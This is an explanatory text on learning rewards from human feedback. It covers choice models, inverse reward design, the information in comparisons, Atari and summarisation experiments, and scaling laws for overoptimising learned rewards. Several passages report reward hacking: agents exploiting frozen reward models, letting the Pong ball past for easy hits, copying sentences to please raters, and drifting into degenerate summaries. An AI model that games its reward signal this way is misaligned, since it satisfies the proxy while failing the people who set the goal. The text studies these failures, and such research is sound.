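Engineers train reward models for summaries using the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If a person chooses between two routes that both reach the door, and only one crosses the rug, the choice shows how they feel about crossing the rug but not how much they value reaching the door.

In a demonstration, the person steers the robot across the room. C now contains every route the person could have steered, so the sum in the formula covers all of them, and the demonstrated route counts as better than each of the others. Some of the alternatives never reach the door, so a single demonstration is evidence that the door matters as well as the rug. However, nobody lists the alternatives. If the joystick made the best route impossible but the engineers included that route in C, they will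 draw the wrong conclusion from the route the person took.

A person gives a correction by pushing the robot's arm while the robot is moving, and C contains all the pushes they could have given. ψ converts a push into a trajectory by smoothly bending the robot's planned route through the point to which the person moved the arm. The start and end of the route stay fixed, so a correction, like the comparison above, carries no information about the door.

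In the last case, people send no deliberate message. Suppose the shortest way to the door crosses a carpet that is still spotless after people have lived in the house for years. They have presumably been walking around it. Here C contains the states in which the robot might have found the room, and ψ maps each state to the histories of human behaviour that would have produced it. The idea comes from a 2019 paper by Shah and others. Jeon and colleagues altered its calculation slightly to fit the formula.

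### Updating on an answer

The formula gives the probability of a choice given what the person wants. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer what the person wants from the choice they made. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that someone with that reward function would have made that choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose an engineer is building a summariser for a newspaper and does not know whether its summaries should serve doctors, shareholders or general readers. Each possibility starts with a probability of 1/3. The summariser writes two summaries of an article about a heart medicine. Summary A mentions the patients' kidney disease, summary B mentions the company's revenue, and someone at the newspaper prefers A. The rewards below are invented, and β is 1.

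| Intended reader | r(A) − r(B) | Chance of preferring A | After one answer | After a second answer for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Shareholder | −1 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| General reader | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For the doctor, the calculation is 1/3 × 0.88 = 0.29. The other two products are 0.09 and 0.17. The three add up to 0.55, and 0.29 / 0.55 is 0.53.

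The result depends on β, which represents how reliable the engineer assumes the judge to be. With β = 5, a very reliable judge, a single answer would have cut the shareholder's probability to 0.004. With β = 0, the probabilities would not have changed. An engineer who overestimates the judges' reliability will therefore rule out possibilities too early.

An agent can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying its belief in each candidate reward by the probability of each piece of feedback under that reward. This assumes that the pieces are independent given the reward, which is false when people choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it onto a better route probably saw no better route within reach. In a small simulated world with lava, Jeon and colleagues found that a robot that took this choice into account ruled out more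 wrong rewards than one that did not. When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, taking the choice into account made the robot's inferences worse.

### A written reward as one more piece of evidence

Shah and colleagues' proposal to treat a reward function as evidence has an exact form in this model. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had worked it out before Jeon and colleagues showed that it was another special case. C contains the reward functions that the designer might have written, and ψ maps each of them to the behaviour it would produce in the environment the designer had in mind. A written reward is therefore probable to the extent that

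exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour it produces in that environment)

is large. The designer does not have to be able to state the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes her as knowing it implicitly, much as Polanyi's witness knows a face.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on a map of dirt and grass, and writes a reward that covers both. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. A robot that follows the reward literally drives straight across the lava, because the reward includes no penalty for it.

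Inverse reward design treats the engineer's formula as good evidence about grass but not about lava. If she had not minded grass, she would probably have written a different reward. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test map as one that ignored it, so every possible value for lava explains her formula equally well. The robot therefore remains as uncertain as it was at the start about lava and anything else she had no occasion to decide.

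What the robot does next depends on how it plans. Suppose crossing the lava saves four steps, each step loses the robot one point, and the robot considers three values for lava equally likely: −10, 0 and +10. Lava is worth nothing on average, so a robot that maximises its average reward crosses it, for an average gain of four points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst plausible reward. In the worst case, lava is worth −10 and crossing is six points worse than going round, so the robot goes round.

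In their simulations, the designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot avoided lava that the literal one drove into. In a second test, which resembled CoastRunners, two sensors agreed about every terrain on the training map, but only one of them registered lava as the target. The literal robot could be drawn to the lava, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only fifty raw measurements of each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a simple function of those measurements, but did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained without lava.

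Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious will avoid anything its designer did not foresee, even a pot of gold. Inverse reward design identifies which cases need a decision but not what the decision should be, and the researchers expect the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for working out what to ask the designer.

### What a wider channel can mean

Feedback could expand what people can communicate to an agent in at least four ways. People could send more kinds of message, put more information into each one, respond to what the agent has done, or give guidance on cases that nobody foresaw. A method can offer only some of these.

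*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to use other kinds of message, including facial expressions, tone of voice and brain signals. One brain signal is a dip in electrical activity that appears within about 300 milliseconds of seeing an error. But a new kind of message helps an agent learn what its designer wants only if it lets the agent distinguish between intentions that it couldn't tell apart using the existing kinds. An error signal would add little except speed and convenience to a system that already lets the person press a button marked "wrong".

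The information in a message has a standard measure, the bit, which is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Mistakes reduce it. If a rater gives the right answer with probability p and errs at random, each answer can carry at most

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

An answer from a perfect rater gives at most one bit, and an answer from a rater who guesses gives none. For a rater who is right 84 per cent of the time, H(p) is 0.63, so the capacity is about 0.37 bit. A badly chosen question yields less than the capacity. The question about summaries A and B yielded only about 0.2 bit on average, partly because a general reader would have been equally likely to choose either summary.

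Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that comparisons yield "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". The formula gives a similar figure, about 400 to 540 bits, from their estimate of 750 comparisons an hour and their raters' error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. A page of program code holds thousands of bits, even after compression, so a written reward function can carry more bits than an hour of comparisons. But people do not know how to put what they want into a reward function, whereas a few hundred bits of comparisons can all be about what the designer cares about.

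People can also say how much better one option is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that correcting dangerous medical advice and fixing a spelling mistake each count as one win in a set of comparisons. They prove that no method can always find the best available model from comparisons alone, because training has to trade improvements on one question against losses on another. They therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better of two chatbot answers, covering more than 25,000 pairs. Raters said this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on the choices. The first model had an advantage because it had already seen amounts, but the result does show that the amounts are more than noise. Nobody actually paid, so the amounts may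 differ from what people would give up.

The number of bits a learner needs depends on what it already knows. Picking out one intention from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, or at least 55 answers from the rater who is right 84 per cent of the time. If the learner can narrow the field to eight beforehand, it needs only three bits, and nine well-chosen answers might be enough. A language model has read a great deal of what people have written about good and bad summaries, so it starts much closer to the second case. *From Weights to Words* (2026) applies the same idea to differences between people. If everyone's preferences vary along a few shared dimensions, a system can learn an individual's preferences more efficiently.

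Prior knowledge can also mislead an agent. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each intention by the likelihood of the feedback, so an intention that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever people say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot work well unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. The language models that dropped the statistics from summaries of medical trials also had strong priors, and a physician would need to give more than a few answers to shift them.

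A designer writes a formula before the agent has done anything, but can compare two attempts only after the agent has made them. The person comparing them therefore only has to recognise bad behaviour, not foresee it. For example, someone who watched the CoastRunners boat catch fire in the lagoon could have rated that attempt poorly at once, even if they hadn't thought of lagoons in advance.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari

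Ibarz and colleagues combined two kinds of feedback, demonstrations and comparisons, on nine Atari games with the score hidden from the agent. An expert player first recorded three to nine games of each. The agent learned to imitate these recordings and then played for itself, while an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips. A reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the rewards it predicted. The longest runs used 6,800 comparisons. Most comparisons came from a program that used the hidden score, but human contractors supplied them in some runs.

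Adding about 1,000 comparisons to demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They helped most in games where an agent has to explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone produced no progress, because an agent that moves at random hardly ever does anything worth preferring. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

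The table gives average scores for some of the games. Agents in both of the right-hand columns also had the demonstrations.

| Game | Expert player | Agent trained on feedback | Agent trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |

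The agent surpassed the expert in Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not have achieved. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it reached less than a tenth of the expert's score, but even the agent with access to the score reached only about a seventh, so most of the gap has little to do with feedback. Demonstrations could also hold an agent back, as in Enduro, where the expert was mediocre and agents trained without demonstrations did better.

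Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep giving feedback as an agent's behaviour changes. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. They found behaviour that the frozen model scored highly, and their real score collapsed as the predicted reward rose. When annotators continued to compare behaviour during training, they marked such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and the problem did not persist. The frozen and updated models had learned from the same kind of feedback, so the difference in results came from when the feedback was given.

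Jeon and colleagues later found a reason for putting demonstrations first. In simulated grid worlds, they had a program choose whichever kind of feedback would narrow down the reward most. It chose demonstrations early on, when it had little information about the reward, and comparisons later, to settle details. Developers of language models commonly follow the same order, training first on examples written by people and then on comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also states that this works well in practice, but notes that training may lose, or never use, information that only the demonstrations contain.

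### Which kind of feedback is most informative

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses Jeon and colleagues' model to compare four types of feedback, namely demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations ruled out the most rewards when there were only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons leave strictly less uncertainty than unlimited feedback of any of the other three types. This is because a perfect demonstration places one route above all others from the same starting point but does not rank the others against each other, while enough comparisons rank every route.

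The proof assumes a teacher who makes no mistakes and an ideal supply of questions. When Larian and colleagues drew questions at random in a world with lava, emergency stops did better than comparisons. People hit the stop button just before the robot reached the lava, whereas two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched it.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions, which rate a group of similar situations instead of one attempt, usually did best. This is weaker evidence for descriptions than it seems, because a program generated all the feedback from the true reward, and Metz and colleagues admit that collecting such descriptions from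 people would be difficult. Combining all six kinds gave mixed results. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination did as well as the best single kind, but on the two-legged Walker2d it did no better than the average one.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) trained two reward models from Mistral 7B, a small language model, using comparisons for one and both comparisons and demonstrations for the other. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the first scored 71.15 per cent and the second 72.63. Nearly all of the gain came from questions about reasoning, and the second model was slightly worse on difficult chat questions. Adding demonstrations therefore helped, but much less than it did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A language model can already produce answers worth comparing, which the Atari agents could not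 do without being shown how.

### When several intentions fit the same feedback

More feedback does not always reduce uncertainty. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what an agent still does not know after infinitely many demonstrations or comparisons. If two reward functions would have led people to give the same feedback, the agent cannot tell them apart by collecting more of it.

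Some of this ambiguity does no harm. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every summary changes nothing, and the best summary stays the best. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which turns a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the situation the agent leaves, a is its action, s′ is the situation it enters, γ is a discount slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less, and Φ can assign any number to each situation. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for an amount fixed by where the agent started, so the best policy is the same under R and R′, and an expert would behave identically whichever one they wanted. The points in CoastRunners did not have this form, because they accumulated with every circuit of the lagoon instead of cancelling.

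Skalse and colleagues show that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the feedback leads to the same result in the intended use. If a robot learns a reward on a map without lava, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot stays on such maps, but not if it moves to maps with lava. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave a reward undetermined in a way that matters in another.

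Suppose that in every pair of summaries shown to raters, the more accurate summary also copied more sentences from the article. "Prefer accurate summaries" and "prefer copied sentences" would predict the same answers, and ten million more pairs of that kind would not distinguish them, but one pair in which the copied sentences are misleading would. Larian and colleagues ran a test on fifty grid worlds, holding back ten. They selected the worlds and questions that ruled out the most remaining candidate rewards. The learned rewards produced perfect or nearly perfect behaviour in the ten worlds held back, while the same number of randomly chosen questions generally left errors. Their program knew the true reward when it chose what to ask, whereas a real designer would have to guess where the candidates disagree.

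### Errors in the model of the person

β creates another ambiguity in the formula. A person who wants r and has β = 1 makes each choice with the same probability as a person who wants −r and has β = −1, and so is most likely to pick what they like least. The second person is implausible, but no amount of feedback can rule them out. Engineers therefore have to assume something about how people choose before they can learn what people want, and even a plausible assumption may be wrong.

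*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid world with a large reward at the top and a small one at the bottom. The person sees only a few steps ahead, notices the small reward and walks to it. A robot that assumes the choice model concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one, whereas a robot that knew the person was short-sighted could allow for it. Across the simulated biases, assuming the wrong kind of person hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did.

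Adjusting β helps with some errors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each chatbot user is when choosing between two replies, so that careless answers count for less. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting β to the person is useful but cannot always make up for a systematic bias. A low β describes someone who errs in all directions, so it does not fit a short-sighted person, who always errs in the same one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states that a model that cannot explain people's behavior when their reward is known cannot recover an unknown reward from their behavior.

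The Bradley–Terry model also derives the strength of a preference from how often people choose one option over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would reject both the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, so the model would treat the two as equally important. The amounts their raters offered also clustered more tightly around the middle than the model implies, with fewer extreme values.

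Small errors in the model of the person matter little if they cause only small errors in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that this holds under certain conditions, and presents it as grounds for optimism, since better models of people should then give better rewards. But errors in the model are not always small. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong, the contractors instead gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points, perhaps to encourage good habits. The reward model was trained as if they had followed the instruction, and the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball past and collecting an easy hit on the restart.

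## Learning to summarise from human comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents learned by a method that some of the same researchers had published a year earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that had no reward function. Having a person score everything an agent did was impractical, because training can take thousands of hours of experience. They therefore trained a reward model on human judgements of less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, and used it to score the rest. Within three years, researchers at OpenAI had used the same idea to train a summariser.

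### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, as in Ibarz and colleagues', people compared pairs of short clips while the agent trained on the rewards that a model predicted, but the agent had no demonstrations to start from. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a person would pick the first. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer was random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

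Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for agents to do nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results varied. In *Enduro*, a driving game, the agent trained on human answers beat the one trained on the score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score only rewards overtaking. In *Q\*bert* the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips are confusing. The human labour for one Atari game would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

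All of these tasks already had a reward function, so the researchers could only use them to test whether comparisons recover a known goal. Christiano and colleagues therefore also taught Hopper, the one-legged robot, to do backflips. Nobody had written a reward for a backflip, and demonstrating one with a robot of that shape would be hard. The researchers compared 900 pairs of clips themselves in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

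### The smart copiers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method, previously used on robots, to text. They used a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Raters read a passage with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best. The researchers found that 5,000 of these choices were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a happy tone, and they collected 60,000 for summaries.

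Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news. The raters slightly preferred an even cruder method, which was to copy only the first three sentences.

The instructions told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues themselves checked thirty summaries of Reddit posts from each of two models, and found 26 accurate from the copying model and 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. The researchers attribute that preference to speed, because a rater can check very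 quickly whether a sentence appears in the source, so those who mainly checked for copying could get through more work.

The researchers collected answers continuously while the model trained, so they noticed problems too late. By the time the labelling company identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. In a later check, two researchers chose the same Reddit summary 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Two raters agreed 46 per cent of the time, and a researcher and a rater agreed only 38 per cent of the time. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the raters shared a standard that differed from the researchers'.

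### Four steps to a summariser

Several of the same people tried again at OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". They kept 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships and dating, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They avoided training on news because simply copying an article's opening already works too well as a summary, while doing the same with a Reddit post works badly.

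Their main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Both had already learned to predict the next token in 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Training them to summarise then took four steps.

**Imitation.** The input is a post x and the summary y that its author wrote. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token of the summary after the post and the tokens before it. The output is a policy that writes summaries like those of Reddit users. This loss has two weaknesses. It makes no distinction between getting a fact wrong and choosing a different synonym, and it trains the model to reproduce the bad summaries along with the good ones.

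Raters compared two summaries of the same post. Each summary could come from the current policy, an earlier policy or the post's author. Raters first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they understood each one to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then read the post, picked the better summary and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale.

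**The reward model.** Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the imitation policy and gave it a new output, a single number r(x, y) for how good summary y is for post x. If the rater preferred y₁ to y₀, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

This is the comparison formula from Jeon and colleagues' choice model with the rater's reliability fixed at 1, so σ gives the predicted probability that the rater picks y₁. Suppose the reward model scores y₁ 1.5 points above y₀. The predicted probability is then 0.82, and the loss is 0.20 if the rater picks y₁. If the rater picks y₀ instead, the loss is 1.70, and training moves the two scores closer together. This step produces a function that can score any summary of any post without a human rater.

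**Reinforcement learning.** The policy now writes summaries of posts, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the imitation policy it started from, and λ, which was 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. If each of a summary's 48 tokens is 3.5 times as likely under π as under π₀, the logarithm is about 60 and the summary loses three points. The logarithm's average over the policy's summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, measured in nats. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of summary and from drifting into text unlike anything the raters compared.

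A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code had shown what the two terms of such a reward do. One night it reversed the sign of the learned score in the happy-story task, while the reward still pushed the model towards natural text. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit writing very low scores, so with the sign reversed the model learned to write only that, in fluent English, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem in the morning.

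After training a policy, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare its summaries, added these comparisons to the earlier ones and trained a new reward model on all of them. They collected 64,832 comparisons in total. They worked in large batches, so they had time to check the comparisons before using them.

### Teaching the raters

Stiennon and colleagues began by making many comparisons themselves and discussing where they disagreed. They then paid each new rater to complete a training course, which sometimes showed the rater immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They ran a chat room and held office hours and video calls. They also gave each rater some questions that others had answered, and dismissed the raters who performed worst.

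The written instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They also included the caution that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that raters would learn this from practice and feedback. This is direct evidence for the 2021 argument, because the people who knew best what they wanted from a summary could list its qualities but could not write down how to weigh them, even for an intelligent human reader. They therefore also taught the raters with examples and corrections.

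On one set of summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Over all the training data, raters agreed with researchers about 73 per cent of the time. When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent. The rise suggests that oversights caused much of the disagreement, although people can also talk one another into agreeing.

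The new summariser did not just copy. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's wording followed the post, and the larger model trained on feedback scored 46 per cent, slightly less than the imitation model's 49 per cent. Closer work with the raters was probably not the only reason for this, since the models were also much larger and training started from a policy that already paraphrased. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from imitation, which cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts to 6 per cent, but only 11 of the 30 paraphrases they checked were accurate.

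### What readers preferred

Models trained only to imitate human-written summaries did not match their quality. Raters preferred the summaries of even a 13-billion-parameter imitation model to those written by the posts' authors only 43 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61 per cent of the time, and those of a 6.7-billion-parameter one about 70 per cent of the time.

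One post came from a woman with two jobs who forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other, and so got no shifts that week. The larger imitation model wrongly wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week. The feedback model of the same size correctly wrote that she had not been scheduled, and included the question of how she could redeem herself. A rater gave the first summary 3 out of 7 and the second 5. The woman's own summary got 6, so the feedback model's summaries were not always rated above the human ones.

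The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can include more of the post. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that raters would still prefer the larger model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. The difference in human effort is harder to adjust for. The imitation models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of carefully supervised work. The researchers lacked the resources to have people spend as many hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Their experiment therefore shows that comparisons improved a summariser, but not that an hour of comparing improves it more than an hour of writing.

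They then gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Reddit summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback on Reddit summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Imitation of news summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
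| Human-written news summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. What it had learned about good summaries therefore applied beyond dating advice. The last row looks like a repeat of the shortcut from 2019, so the researchers checked a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, a rater had scored the opening sentences at least three points above the human summary, with good reason. Thirteen of those human summaries left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article.

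Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward model with ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. When both summaries in a pair came from an imitation model, ROUGE scored the rater's preferred summary higher about 57 per cent of the time. When both came from the larger feedback model, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward model matched the rater's preference 62 per cent of the time. To test each score as a target, they had the smaller imitation model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and its best result was much worse than the reward model's.

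### How much 64,832 answers can convey

The comparisons contained surprisingly little information. Two raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If each errs independently and equally often, each must be right about 84 per cent of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. By the capacity formula from the previous section, an answer from such a rater carries at most 0.36 bit, so

64,832 × 0.36 ≈ 23,300 bits,

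or roughly 3 kilobytes, which is about 500 words of plain text. Even flawless raters could have supplied no more than 8 kilobytes. The raters' confidence marks contained some further information, but the loss formula does not use them.

Three kilobytes is too little to teach a machine English, let alone what a work schedule is or why it matters that a boss is intimidating, so the model must have known all of this before the first comparison. It learned most of it from the hundreds of billions of tokens in pretraining, and some from the Reddit summaries it imitated, which came to at least about 3 million tokens. It could already write both good and bad summaries, and the comparisons changed which it wrote. Accordingly, doubling the reward model's number of parameters raised its accuracy at predicting raters' choices by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised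 it by only 1.1.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports this explanation. It measures how long a program has to be to make a pretrained model good at a task. A few kilobytes could be enough for strong results in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. But reaching a high standard with a model that had only been pretrained often took megabytes or more. The paper did not test summarising.

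This helps explain why three kilobytes of human feedback were enough here. That much feedback can select among standards the model has already learned from its training text, but it could hardly convey one the model has never encountered, such as the priorities of a specialist whose field rarely appears in that text.

### Optimising the learned reward too far

The policy trained on a reward model, which is a proxy for the raters who produced the data. The proxy was good in many respects. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, a change that a count of shared words could hardly detect, the larger reward model gave the original the higher score 97 per cent of the time.

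Other tests found odd differences between the reward models' scores and human judgement. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the new version about 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. It was biased towards longer summaries. The smaller model had learned that summaries of Reddit posts often end with a request for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, the smaller model gave the altered version the higher score about two thirds of the time.

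Training a policy will expose such gaps. To see how quickly, Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty step by step, let policies drift further from the imitation model and asked raters to compare the results with human summaries. They trained these policies with an earlier reward model. At first the raters' approval rose with the predicted reward. Then it levelled off and fell while the predicted reward kept rising, until higher predicted rewards went with worse summaries. The policies behind the main results had drifted 14 and 18 nats. Another policy had drifted 250 nats. When given a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, it wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and questions about old scars used many of the same phrases and ended with pleas for "halp". The summaries still gave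 the rough gist of each post.

Tracing this curve in detail takes a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They could then optimise a small model as hard as they liked and look up what the gold model made of the result. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

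- R = d(a − b d) when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, and
- R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. Roughly, a is how fast the true reward rises at first, and b is how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the height of the peak and how far the policy can go before reaching it. Gao and colleagues fitted that formula to experiments that picked the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

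Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did hardly better than chance. In these experiments, the penalty for drifting only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the curve, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the true reward falls, instead of just levelling off, mostly because of answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Simple random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Choosing high scores would then partly mean choosing lucky errors, which would make gains smaller than predicted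 but would not turn them into losses.

The problem also affects methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same pattern for reinforcement learning, direct methods and picking the best of many answers.

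Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps, as it did in Atari. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of retraining with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a policy that may drift K nats, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

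√min(log M, K).

The proof treats training as choosing from a set of answers of random quality. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the others, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of the compared answers. That best answer improves slowly as the set grows. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. The formula also implies that K, the distance a policy is allowed to drift, should grow in step with log M, because drifting less wastes some of the comparisons and drifting more risks over-optimisation.

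The proof assumes that learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers, which is not true of language. Aouad and colleagues still found the predicted curve when they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The curve fitted slightly less closely when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the predicted square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If the formula is right, doubling Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would have raised the ceiling by only about 3 per cent.

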